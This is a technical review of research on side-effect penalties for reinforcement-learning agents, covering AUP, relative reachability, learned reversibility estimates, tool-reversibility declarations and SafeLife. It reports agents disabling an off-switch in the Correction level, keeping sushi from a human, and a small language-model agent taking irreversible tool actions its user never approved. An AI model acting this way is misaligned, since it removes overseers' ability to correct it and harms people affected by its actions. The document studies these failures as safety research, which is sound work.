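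The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Turner recalled on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that episodes last 15 or 20 steps. Finishing the task earns 1 point. Causing the side effect subtracts 2 points, a penalty the agent never observes, so an agent that causes the side effect while finishing the task scores −1.

Each of the 30 auxiliary rewards gives every state a random number between 0 and 1. The learner filled all 30 tables from the same experience, taking a random action 80% of the time for the first 4,000 episodes and 10% of the time for the last 2,000. The discount factor γ was 0.996 and the penalty weight λ was 0.67.

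This training budget is generous: at 20 steps an episode, it allows up to 120,000 steps. Correction has only about 19 states, according to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an informal blog post about the experiments. With five actions, each table has about 95 entries, so the average entry could get more than 1,200 updates. The exploration also protects against the missing experience that reversed the penalties in the three-state example, because during the first phase each action, including waiting, has at least a 16% chance of being chosen every time the agent visits a state.

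Two of the seven agents used Q-learning. One had no penalty. The other, model-free AUP, learned the AUP reward and compared each action with a single no-op. The remaining five agents planned by searching nine steps ahead in a simulator. The full AUP planner used the stepwise inaction baseline with inaction rollouts. Three variants each changed one design choice: one used the starting state as its baseline, one used inaction since the start, and one penalized only losses. These four planners took their auxiliary Q-values from model-free AUP's tables. The fifth used relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a λ of 0.2.

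The plain Q-learner failed Options and Damage, and every agent with a penalty passed both. Only the starting-state variant failed Interference, by keeping the sushi from the human. The relative reachability agent and the AUP planner with the inaction baseline failed Offset because they put the vase back after rescuing it and collecting the reward. Correction was the hardest level, and only the full AUP planner and the AUP variant with the inaction baseline left the off-switch alone. The full AUP planner was therefore the only agent to pass all five levels.

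Most of these failures result from the choice of baseline or from counting only losses, for the reasons given in the first section, and exact values would not prevent them. The ablation also provides little evidence about whether AUP is a better measure than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses.

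### Why the learner disables the off-switch

Model-free AUP disables the switch in Correction, while the full AUP planner, which uses the same auxiliary tables, does not. Model-free AUP does this because it relies on a one-step comparison. The agent could still disable the switch one step later, so the compared values are almost equal, as in the off-switch example in the first section.

The values in that example are 250 and 249. Dividing their difference by the scale and multiplying by 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.003, compared with a task reward of 1. The values are exact, so more training would not have solved the problem.

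The planner's rollouts include the shutdown. Well before the ninth step, the environment shuts down the agent that only waited, so that agent's auxiliary values are zero by then. The difference is almost the entire auxiliary value, whereas in the one-step comparison it was less than half a percent of that value. On AXRP, Turner described the one-step comparison as a rollout of length one.

The planner also differs from the model-free agent in that it searches for its actions instead of learning them. Planning alone doesn't explain the planner's success, because the starting-state variant also plans and still disables the switch. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the same failure to account for delayed effects.

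When λ is above 1, the model-free agent does leave the off-switch alone, but only because it has nothing to gain by reaching the goal. Doing so ends the episode and takes the auxiliary values to about zero, which incurs a penalty of about λ. This exceeds the task reward of 1, and at these settings the agent never finished a level. Looking only at the off-switch would give the false impression that the penalty was working. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a λ this high and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. In Options, lowering it too far made the agent cause the side effect again.

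The failure in Correction results from relying on learned estimates, even though errors in those estimates do not cause it. Rollouts need a model of the environment, and Turner and colleagues write that it is not clear how to capture delayed effects without one. An agent that has only learned Q-values can make only the one-step comparison.

### Discount factors that are too low or too high

Learning seems to be the problem when γ is very high. Turner and colleagues varied γ for the model-free agent and got the best results in Options at about 0.996, with worse results at higher and lower values.

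At low γ, auxiliary values by definition depend mostly on the next few states, and because the auxiliary rewards are random, neighboring states can have quite different rewards. A step that the agent can immediately undo can be penalized by up to 10% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.4% at γ = 0.996. Agents with a low γ are therefore penalized heavily just for moving around.

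Performance fell at even higher values of γ, although by this reasoning it should have improved, since a higher γ reduces the penalty for reversible steps relative to irreversible ones. Turner and colleagues attribute the drop to the amount of experience the agent needs to learn the auxiliary values. They report no run with exact values at these discount factors, which would have settled the question, but simple arithmetic supports their explanation.

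Take a state where the agent can stay and collect an auxiliary reward r at every step. Suppose the table entry for staying starts at 0. At a learning rate of 1, which the experiments used, each visit replaces the entry Q with r + γQ. After k visits it is

$$r\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

which approaches the exact value r/(1 − γ) more slowly the closer γ is to 1.

| γ | Exact value for r = 1 | Visits needed to reach 90% of it |
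|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.996 | 250 | 575 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,302 |

The agent visits some states far more often than others, so their entries are too low by different amounts and the errors don't cancel in the subtraction. Suppose two dead ends both give a reward of 0.5 per step, so each is worth exactly 125 at γ = 0.996. If the agent has spent 600 steps in one and 100 in the other, their learned values are about 114 and 41. The penalty for entering one of them would then depend heavily on how often the agent had been there before.

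### A learning artifact in Interference

In one early result, learning failed in a different table. At a λ of about 1.1, the model-free agent kept the sushi from the human in Interference. (The early notation used an "impact budget" N instead of λ, with λ = 100/N, and this run had N = 90.) Turner suspected that the online learning process was at fault, because planners with the same budget and the learned auxiliary values consistently behaved well, and later confirmed this. In the paper, the model-free agent passes the level.

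If planners did well with those auxiliary values, the error was probably in the table for the AUP reward, which the model-free agent uses to choose its actions. That table is hard to learn because its reward keeps changing while the auxiliary tables fill up. With a learning rate of 1, each entry holds only its latest target, so an entry last updated early in training still reflects an early version of the penalty. The choice of λ may have added to the problem. When λ is above 1, the agent does better to stand still, for a total of zero, than to finish the task, and a small leftover error is enough to make some other action look better than standing still.

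An agent can therefore estimate the penalty well and still act on it badly. In the same early runs, the agent succeeded in 14 of 20 trials in the box level, which Turner thought was low and expected to improve.

### Learning which states are reachable

Relative reachability needs a different kind of table, with an entry for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues learned one in the experiments for their 2018 paper, which they revised in 2019. At the start, the table lists each state as reachable only from itself, with a value of 1, and every other entry is 0. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it checks whether the move completes a shorter path between any two states x and y. The update amounts to

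$$R(x;y) \leftarrow \max\left(R(x;y),\; \gamma_r\, R(x;s)\, R(s';y)\right)$$

The exploration rate fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 9,000 episodes and stayed at 0 for another 1,000.

In a deterministic level, every path the agent has found is real, so the estimates are never too high. They can be too low on either side of the subtraction, with opposite effects. If the agent hasn't yet found a way from the baseline state to some state y, the penalty omits the loss of y. For example, the agent isn't penalized for locking the door to a room it has never entered. If the agent hasn't yet found a way to y from its current state, the penalty includes a loss that may not be real.

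Both errors occur in the three-state example, where the agent in A can either move to B and back or enter D, which it can't leave. The table below gives the relative reachability penalties at γ_r = 0.9, with waiting in A as the baseline.

| Moves the agent has made so far | Penalty for moving to B | Penalty for dropping into D |
|---|---|---|
| The drop into D | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| The drop, and the move to B | 0.63 | 0.63 |
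| The drop, the move to B, and the return to A | 0.06 | 0.63 |

At first, the penalty for the reversible move is almost twice the penalty for the irreversible drop. The learned values don't yet reflect that the agent can get back from B or that D cuts it off from B. Three moves in separate episodes are enough to make every relevant entry exact. In a level with a few dozen states, 9,000 episodes of exploration should be plenty. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both relative reachability and AUP performed well in all three main levels.

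This learning method doesn't work in random environments, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose an agent on a ledge can only get home by a jump that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and otherwise ends in a pit. At γ_r = 0.99, the exact reachability of home from the ledge is about 0.01. After one successful jump, the table would put it at 0.99, and later falls would never lower that value because the update keeps the maximum. The agent would then receive almost no penalty for climbing onto the ledge.

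### What the convergence remarks mean

Krakovna and colleagues mention convergence problems in two quite different cases. In one, they left out AUP without discounting "due to convergence issues", which more training would not have fixed. Their update for auxiliary values sets the value of a state x to at least its reward plus the discounted value of a state one step away. Without a discount, if the agent can stay in a state with a reward of 0.5 per step, every update adds another 0.5 to that state's value. The exact value is infinite, so the estimate cannot converge.

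Krakovna and colleagues also report a result they found surprising on their Vase level, which is the conveyor-belt task of Offset. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability led the agent to put the vase back, as expected. Discounted AUP with a penalty on losses only should have done the same, but the agent sometimes left the vase alone. They think this is probably a convergence problem. If they are right, the agent behaved well because it had learned its penalty badly, so good behavior in a gridworld is weak evidence that an agent's learned values are accurate.

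The way they chose the penalty weight also makes the results look better. For each penalty in each level, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average hidden score, which a designer outside a gridworld would not have. Choosing the weight this way corrects any learned penalty that is uniformly too large or too small.

The choice of weight may also explain a disagreement between the two groups. Krakovna and colleagues report that every penalty with the starting-state baseline kept the agent from disabling the off-switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues tested a starting-state planner with λ fixed at 0.67, and it disabled the switch. A large enough weight stops the agent from doing anything, which counts as a pass in this level. Both groups found that, with the inaction baseline, penalizing all change keeps the agent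 from disabling the switch, but penalizing only losses does not.

### Tables checked against exact solutions

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues compared what their agents had learned with an exact solution, which neither of these studies did. Using their auxiliary reward based on possible future tasks, they trained tabular Q-learners for 50,000 episodes in the simpler levels and for a million in a Sokoban level with two boxes and two coins. Every agent converged to the policy that value iteration, an exact method, gives for the same reward. With a no-op baseline, the agents caused no side effects or interference in any level small enough for the tables to fit in memory.

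The 2020 experiments also did without the perfect model that the agent in the 2018 paper used to predict the effect of a no-op. Instead, the agent relied on its own experience of no-ops and assumed that nothing would change in any state where it hadn't yet tried one. That assumption is wrong wherever a conveyor belt is running, but the results were similar to those with an exact model. This is the best evidence that a table can be good enough. The evidence is limited to choosing actions, because Krakovna and colleagues compared policies, and a policy can be optimal even if the values behind it are somewhat off.

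What would AUP achieve if the auxiliary values had no error at all? In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues computed them exactly by policy iteration and used Q-learning only for the AUP reward. They ran Options and Damage with 20 random auxiliary rewards, and they changed the scoring. The agent acts for ten steps without knowing the true reward function R, then learns it and behaves optimally from there. Its score is

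$$\sum_{i=0}^{9}\gamma^i R(s_i) + \gamma^{10}\, V_R^*(s_{10})$$

A high score means that the agent left itself in a good position for whatever it turned out to want.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with an agent without the penalty, using 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions. In Options, AUP scored higher on 780 of them, and its average advantage over all 1,000 was 15.59. In Damage, it scored higher on 493, which is no better than chance, and its average advantage was 1.22 on a scale where values can reach 250. The researchers say they are unsure why the results differ between levels.

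This may be because the pacing human changes the state at every step, so the agent can never stay in the state with the highest random reward. Bumping into the human removes them and lets the agent stay in a state it chooses. Under a random reward function, the agent may gain as much from this as it loses.

AUP was ahead by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage on the reward function people would want, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for the side effect. With the sign of that reward reversed, AUP was behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. The penalty worked in both levels. But the 50/50 result in Damage can't be due to badly learned auxiliary values, because the agent hadn't learned them.

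### What small deterministic levels leave out

In all of these experiments, the agent learns how bad a side effect is by causing it. During the random phase, it can push the box into the corner repeatedly because the level resets each time. This does no harm in a gridworld, but a robot that has to break vases to learn that they can't be repaired is of little use. Krakovna and colleagues treat avoiding harm during training as a separate problem, called safe exploration, which their penalty doesn't solve.

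The levels also give the agent very few ways to fail. In Options the choice is essentially between two routes, and an agent passes if it penalizes the worse route sufficiently more than the better one. Large errors in the auxiliary values would go unnoticed unless they changed that choice. None of the four papers reports how far its learned table values were from the exact ones.

Training and testing also take place in the same level. A table has a separate entry for each state or pair of states, so what the agent learns about one box position doesn't carry over to another. If a wall moves, the agent has to start again. The training needed seems to grow quickly as boxes and coins are added, rising from 50,000 episodes to a million for two boxes and two coins. With three boxes and three coins, only a neural network was feasible.

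## Neural estimates of reachability set beside exact ones

When a level is too large for a table, the agent needs a neural network to estimate its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods in levels small enough for both, using a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Agents using the network avoided most of the side effects that agents using the table avoided, but some of the network-trained agents ignored the penalty completely.

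### The future-task reward

Suppose that as soon as the agent finishes its task, it gets a second one in the environment as it left it. The second task is to reach some goal state g, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. Arriving after n steps is worth γⁿ. The reward for being in state s is then

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \lambda\, D(s)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\right]$$

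where N_g(s) is the number of steps the best policy takes from s to g, and λ is the weight (β in the paper). D(s) is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before that, because the paper treats γ as the probability that the current task goes on for another step.

On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to stop the customer in the sushi restaurant from eating, because once the sushi is eaten, no state containing it can be reached. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add an imaginary reference agent. It starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing since the episode began, and the second task gives a reward only once both agents have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the task is worth γ to the power max(n, n′).

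In a deterministic environment, that is simply the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The loss that relative reachability counts for the same goal is

$$\max\left(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n},\, 0\right) = \gamma^{n'} - \min\left(\gamma^{n}, \gamma^{n'}\right)$$

The agent cannot affect γⁿ′, which depends only on what happens without the agent, so reducing the loss is equivalent to increasing the future-task reward. In the three-state example, the agent in A can wait, move to B and back, or drop into D permanently. The average over the three goals is 0.93 for waiting, 0.87 for moving and 0.30 for dropping. Compared with waiting, moving lowers the average by 0.06 and dropping lowers it by 0.63, which are exactly the relative reachability penalties.

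The equivalence fails when the environment is random. Suppose both agents are in the same state, where each has a 50% chance of reaching the goal in one step and otherwise never reaches it. The chance that both reach it is 1/4, so the task is worth γ/4. If the real agent moves to a state from which it is certain to reach the goal in one step, the task is worth γ/2. The agent therefore has a reason to depart from the baseline, even though every value is exact. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the two agents under the same random events, but they don't see how to do that outside a simulator.

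Exact values also measure only what the agent itself could still do, a limitation that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out in both this reward and AUP. An agent that locks a cupboard and keeps the key keeps almost all of its own options, however much the cupboard's owner loses.

### One network for all goals

The network version is a universal value function approximator, a design that Tom Schaul and coauthors introduced in 2015. It takes both a state and a goal as input, whereas an ordinary value network takes only a state and outputs its value for one fixed reward. The goal input lets it estimate the value of any state for any goal, including pairs the agent has never tried.

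Krakovna and colleagues use two small sub-networks. One turns the current state into a list of five numbers, φ(s), and the other turns the goal into five numbers, ψ(g). The dot product of the two lists is a score, and a sigmoid function converts the score to a value between 0 and 1:

$$V(s, g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\varphi(s)\cdot\psi(g)}}$$

Each sub-network has one hidden layer of 30 units. These sizes came from a search that also included up to three hidden layers, 200 units and lists of 50 numbers, so a larger network was apparently no better.

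After each step from state x to state y, the agent picks 10 goals at random from a store of 100 states it has encountered. For each goal, it moves the estimate for x toward γ times the best estimate from y. Whenever the agent encounters a state that isn't in the store, that state has a 1% chance of replacing a random stored one, so a stored state lasts for about 10,000 such encounters on average. As the agent explores less, the store probably fills up with states along its usual route.

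Unreachable goals are the difficult case for this design. Their exact value is 0, but a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, and with typical starting weights it outputs something near 0.5. The agent never gets direct evidence that a goal is unreachable, so the estimate falls only because each update multiplies by γ. If the network treated every pair of states separately, getting from 0.5 to 0.05 would take 45 updates at γ = 0.95 and 230 at γ = 0.99. Taking the best estimate from y also pushes values upward, for the reason Thrun and Schwartz gave. Until the estimates have come down, goals lost to an irreversible action still appear reachable, and the penalty for that action is too small.

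### What the comparison found

Sushi is the restaurant level, and Box is the level in which the agent can push a box into a corner. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Soko-coin-2 has two boxes and two coins, and Soko-coin-3 has three of each. The agent gets 1 point per coin and can collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into positions they can't get out of.

The table below gives the number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other levels) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agent no longer explores. "Exact" means a tabular agent. The last four columns are for the future-task reward. Results are averaged over 10 training runs for the exact agents and 50 for the network agents.

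| Level | No auxiliary reward | Return to the start only | Exact, no baseline | Exact, with baseline | Network, no baseline | Network, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
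| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

With the network, the agents cause 88% fewer side effects in Vase than agents without an auxiliary reward, 78% fewer in Box, about 75% fewer in Soko-coin-2 and 65% fewer in Soko-coin-3.

The margins of error suggest that the average of 0.12 comes from 6 of the 50 agents breaking the vase every time, rather than from every agent breaking it in about one episode out of eight. If each agent either always or never causes the side effect, the standard error of an average p over 50 runs is √(p(1 − p)/50). This gives 0.046 for Vase, 0.059 for Box and 0.068 for Sushi without a baseline, and the paper's margins are 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07. So in Box, about 11 of the 50 agents seem to have learned to push the box into the corner every time. A designer who trains one agent would then have roughly a one-in-five chance that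 the penalty doesn't work.

In Sushi without a baseline, the network agent does better than the exact one. The exact reward gives the agent a reason to take the sushi away from the customer, and the exact agent does so in every episode, while the network agent does so in 64% of them. Learning error can therefore weaken a harmful incentive as well as a useful one, although it would be unwise to rely on this. With a baseline, interference rises from 0 for the exact agent to 0.05 for the network agent.

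Overestimated reachability would explain both results. If the network outputs a high value for goals that need an intact vase even after the vase has broken, the agent has little reason to avoid breaking it. Likewise, if the value of goals that involve the sushi stays high after the customer has eaten it, the agent has little reason to interfere. This is a guess, because Krakovna and colleagues report the agents' behavior but not their learned values.

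### Other differences between the two versions

The exact and network agents also differ in their discount factor, which is 0.99 for the exact agents and 0.95 for the network agents. This changes the objective itself. The penalty for losing a state for good is 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty for ending up one step further away from it, so the ratio is 100 for the exact agents and 20 for the network agents. A goal ten steps away has a value of 0.90 at the higher discount factor and 0.60 at the lower one.

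The rule for choosing λ also differs. For each agent, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent could still do its task, which meant collecting the full task reward for exact agents and at least 90% of it for network agents. The looser rule allows a larger λ, which should reduce side effects. It also allows a few runs in which the agent doesn't finish, and an agent that stands still causes no side effects. The difference therefore probably makes the network look better than it is.

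In the two Soko-coin levels, the exact and network agents also trained for different numbers of episodes. In Soko-coin-2, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the network agents for 100,000. At 0.2 seconds per episode, a network run took about five and a half hours, and a million episodes would have taken more than two days for each of the 50 runs. In the smaller levels, both kinds of agent trained for 50,000 episodes.

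The lower discount factor is unlikely to have caused the side effects in Vase. Breaking the vase makes about half of all states unreachable, since the vase is whole in those states. In a small level most of them are only a few steps away, so the exact loss should be around 0.4 at γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. A two-step detour delays a reward of 1, which reduces its discounted value by about 0.1. An agent with exact values should therefore still walk around the vase, so learning error is the most likely explanation for the runs with side effects.

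Soko-coin-2 is harder to judge, since ten times as much training might have removed much of the gap. The paper doesn't include a run of a tabular agent with γ = 0.95, the 90% rule and 100,000 episodes, which would have shown how much. Soko-coin-3 has no exact result to compare with.

### Learned reset values

An agent can avoid many irreversible actions without learning a value for every goal. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a model to estimate only how well a simulated robot could return to its starting state. They wanted to spare people from resetting a robot after every attempt. Krakovna and colleagues describe this method as the future-task reward with a single possible goal. In their experiments, it prevented no side effects in Box or Soko-coin, where the agent can't restore the starting state.

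The robot has a forward policy that does the task and a reset policy that brings it back to the starting state. Before each forward action, the robot checks the Q-value of that action under the reset policy. If the value is below a threshold, the robot cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person has to restore the starting state, which the paper calls a hard reset.

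The reset Q-values can be badly wrong in states the robot has never visited, and the robot relies on those values when it is about to do something new. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of value networks, usually 20, with different random starting weights. Their estimates should be mostly similar in familiar states and vary more in unfamiliar ones. Under the most cautious rule, the agent cancels an action if any network's estimate of its value is below the threshold. If the errors were independent and normally distributed around zero, the lowest of 20 estimates would be about 1.9 standard deviations below the exact value on average, so the agent is more cautious where the estimates vary more.

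In a gridworld with states the agent can't leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. On a task in which a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, a threshold of 80, on a scale from 0 to 100, reduced hard resets by 33% with nearly the same reward. The paper also reports 64% fewer hard resets than standard training on the puck task, but the threshold comparisons are better evidence about side effects. Standard training resets after every episode, so a robot that goes back to the start by itself would need fewer hard resets even if it never avoided an irreversible action.

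On the puck task, an agent with one network failed to learn the task and still needed many hard resets, while agents with larger ensembles needed slightly fewer. In the continuous tasks, it made little difference whether the agent used the lowest, the average or the highest estimate. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's benefit comes mostly from less biased predictions in new states. In the gridworld, however, agents that used the lowest or the average estimate stopped exploring when the threshold was high, and never solved the task. Even with an ensemble, the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one.

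### Learning which way time runs

A broken vase comes after a whole one, and never before it. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, used this regularity to estimate irreversibility without any goals or resets. They let an agent act at random and train a network h to output numbers that increase along its path. One version of their training objective maximizes the average of

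$$\left[h(s') - h(s)\right] - c\left[h(s') - h(s)\right]^2$$

over observed steps from s to s′, where the constant c keeps the differences from growing without limit. Take two states on their own, and let p be the fraction of steps between them that go from s to s′. The best difference is then (2p − 1)/(2c). It is zero if the agent goes back as often as forth, and largest if it never goes back. To turn this into a penalty, they subtract a multiple of any increase in h from the task reward.

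The function h was trained on 4,096 random paths of 128 steps each, in a 7 × 7 world with vases in about half the cells. It stayed flat while the agent moved around and rose by a similar amount each time the agent broke a vase, so h in effect counted broken vases. In Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

The typical error is to treat anything that increases with time as irreversible change. When Rahaman and colleagues added an image that brightened steadily over the episode, h tracked the brightness and rose at every step, whatever the agent did. Random flicker caused much less trouble. In another of their levels, h rose as tomato plants dried out by themselves. Subtracting the change in h after a no-op would cancel a steady drift like the brightening, but their penalty doesn't do this, so it has the old problem of penalizing the agent for changes it didn't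 cause.

The estimate also depends on the policy that collects the data. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of a craftsman who mends broken pottery. In a record of the craftsman's work, whole pots come after broken ones, so h would be higher for whole pots and the penalty would apply to mending. A random policy avoids this problem because random actions don't mend pots, but it rarely reaches the interesting parts of a large environment.

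In the side-effect test, an agent was trained to reach a goal in the vase world within 30 steps. It gained 1 point for each step closer, lost 1 for each step away, and lost 4 for a large jump in h. Over 100 test episodes at each stage of training, the agent with the penalty broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. Both results are shown only as curves. It is unclear how much of the lost success is due to errors in h, because whether the goal could be reached without breaking a vase was not checked, and with vases in half the cells it often couldn't be.

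### Predicting which observation came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, turned the same idea into a classification problem. They take two observations from one stretch of experience, shuffle them, and train a network to predict which came first. The order is always the same when a glass falls off a table and shatters, but either order is equally likely when a rubber ball falls and bounces back. A predicted probability near 1 therefore suggests an irreversible change, and one near 0.5 suggests a reversible change.

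An agent can use the prediction either to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for steps that look irreversible, or to filter its actions by choosing again until it finds one that looks reversible. The filter's threshold applies to the probability of the reverse order, so 0.5 is the strictest setting that makes sense.

The side-effect test uses a grass field with a path around it, and the grass turns brown if the agent walks on it. An ordinary agent takes the shortest route and spoils some of the grass. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021), an account of the work for a wider audience, reports that an agent with the penalty keeps to the path and spoils none.

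When an agent had to balance a pole on a cart, choosing actions at random and filtering them at a threshold of 0.4 kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically managed fewer than 3,000. But the irreversible event in this task is failing the task itself, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter prevents side effects that the reward leaves out.

The network learns the order in which states occurred under one policy, but other orders may be possible. In the three-state example, if the agent starts in A and chooses at random among the available actions, "A before B" and "B before A" are equally common in a long record, so the move to B correctly looks reversible. "D before A" never occurs, so the drop to D looks irreversible. If the data instead come from an agent that has learned to go to B and stay there, "B before A" never occurs either, and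 the reversible move gets the worst possible score. An agent that does its task efficiently rarely retraces its steps, so better training on the task can make this estimate worse.

Another problem is that irreversible actions are rare. Ferret reports that only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, and that some pushes that look final can be undone in 17 moves. If a classifier caught 95% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about 16% of the actions it flagged would be irreversible. A fixed penalty can work despite many false alarms, because the agent can still take a flagged action when the reward is worth it. About half of all Sokoban levels can't be solved without an irreversible push, and the agent with the penalty solved nearly all of them. But a fixed penalty for each flagged step is the same however much the agent destroys in that step.

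### Undoing actions and declaring their effects

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trained a classifier to detect when a robot is already in an irreversible state. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) follows more directly from the work on temporal order, but returns to tabular estimates. For each state and action, the agent keeps a running estimate Φ of how often it returns to that state within K steps, and the penalty is λ(1 − Φ). The simulator can also return the agent to its previous state when the result of a step looks much worse than expected.

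Sorstkins and colleagues tested the learned penalty in two levels. In one, the agent walks along the edge of a cliff. Over 100,000 episodes, it fell an average of 2.209 times per episode without any safety measure and 2.378 times, about 8% more, with the learned penalty alone. In the other level, a taxi simulation, the penalty alone slightly increased illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, from 110.2 to 111.8 per episode. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute these results to repeated states and resets, which distort the estimate. There may also be a simpler reason. Φ measures whether the agent does come back, not whether it could. An agent on its way to the goal doesn't come back, so every good step gets a penalty close to the maximum.

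Rollback alone reduced falls by 99.8%, to 0.004 per episode. However, the agent used 2.4 rollbacks per episode, about as many as the unprotected agent's falls. In the taxi level it used 110.3, again close to the number of illegal actions without rollback. The agent apparently kept making the same mistakes while the simulator undid them, which isn't possible when a robot breaks a real vase.

The initial value of Φ still mattered over 100,000 episodes. The best value was 0 or 0.1 in the cliff level, where it helps to assume that actions are irreversible, and 0.8 to 0.9 in the taxi level, where most moves are harmless. To choose the initial value well, a designer would have to know which kind of environment the agent was in before the agent had learned anything.

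Recent work on language models that act through software tools mostly avoids learning reversibility from experience. *POLAR* (2026) derives a graded reversibility score from a formal description of how tools and data are related. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) have each tool's developer declare whether the tool only reads data, changes something correctable, or does something final, such as sending an email. A program can then check an agent's record for final actions the user never approved. It found 94 in one test of a small model.

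This removes the value estimates, but the model still has to learn to act on the declarations. Kovalenko and Redchych found that a trained model had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of particular tools, and asked much less often with tools it hadn't seen. Adding the declarations to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

Declarations can also be wrong. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested some in controlled experiments and found an exception in how the version-control program Git recovers from a merge, as well as restoration that depended on the browser. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives agents a rewind action that restores both their own context and the files or systems they changed, but it works only inside an environment the developer controls, so it can't recall an email that has left that environment.

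## SafeLife: a learned penalty in a large environment

SafeLife, an environment that Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, has levels with far too many states for anyone to compute a side-effect penalty exactly. In 2020, Turner and colleagues trained agents there with a learned version of AUP, using one auxiliary reward instead of the 30 in their gridworlds. These agents caused fewer side effects than agents without a penalty on all four tasks, with reductions ranging from about a quarter to almost three quarters. This result is still the main evidence that AUP can work outside toy levels.

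### The game

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that all update at once. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies, and every other cell stays as it is. Some patterns are stable under these rules, such as a 2 × 2 block of living cells, in which each cell has three living neighbors. These patterns are also fragile. For example, adding a living cell against one side of a block gives two of the block's cells a fourth living neighbor, and both die.

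The agent can move in four directions, create or remove a living cell next to it, or do nothing. It freezes whichever eight cells surround it, so just walking up to a moving pattern can disturb it. Levels can also contain walls, crates the agent can push, and spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

In the append tasks, the agent earns 3 points for each living cell it adds on a blue square. In the prune tasks, it earns 1 point for each red cell it removes. It loses these points if its work is undone. It also earns 1 point for reaching the exit.

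The levels also contain green patterns, which do not affect the reward. They are often next to the blue squares or among the red cells, and an agent trained only to maximize reward has no incentive to walk around them.

### How the side-effect score works

The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from what they would have been if the agent had never acted. Because spawners make a level random, Wainwright and Eckersley run the level for 1,000 more steps after the agent has finished and record how often each square holds a green cell, rather than comparing single boards. They do the same for a copy of the level without the agent. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5), or 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for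 five. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

An agent that disturbs nothing green in a static level scores 0. Destroying a 2 × 2 block adds 4 points, which fits Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that one disturbed pattern adds about 4. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) gives an example in which the agent places a single cell beside a stable green pattern. The pattern collapses within a few steps, and the level loses four of its seven green cells. The paper's score is the loss divided by the number of green cells, which is 4/7 here.

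Wainwright and Eckersley allow this score only for testing. They would consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty that applies only to green cells, because the agent would then learn to do well on the test rather than to avoid side effects in general.

### From random steps to a penalty

Turner and colleagues gave the AUP agent 5 million steps in most tasks and divided them into three phases.

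For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random, spending 12,500 steps in each of eight levels, and stores pictures of its surroundings. A program shrinks the pictures and converts them to grayscale, and an autoencoder learns to compress them. Its encoder network turns each picture into numbers, in this case only one, and its decoder network tries to rebuild the picture from that number. The number therefore has to capture whichever single feature best distinguishes the pictures. Nobody chose this feature and the paper doesn't identify it, but it might be how full the board is or which of the eight levels the agent is in.

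The number is the auxiliary reward. An agent trains for the next million steps to maximize it, using PPO with a value network modified to output Q-values.

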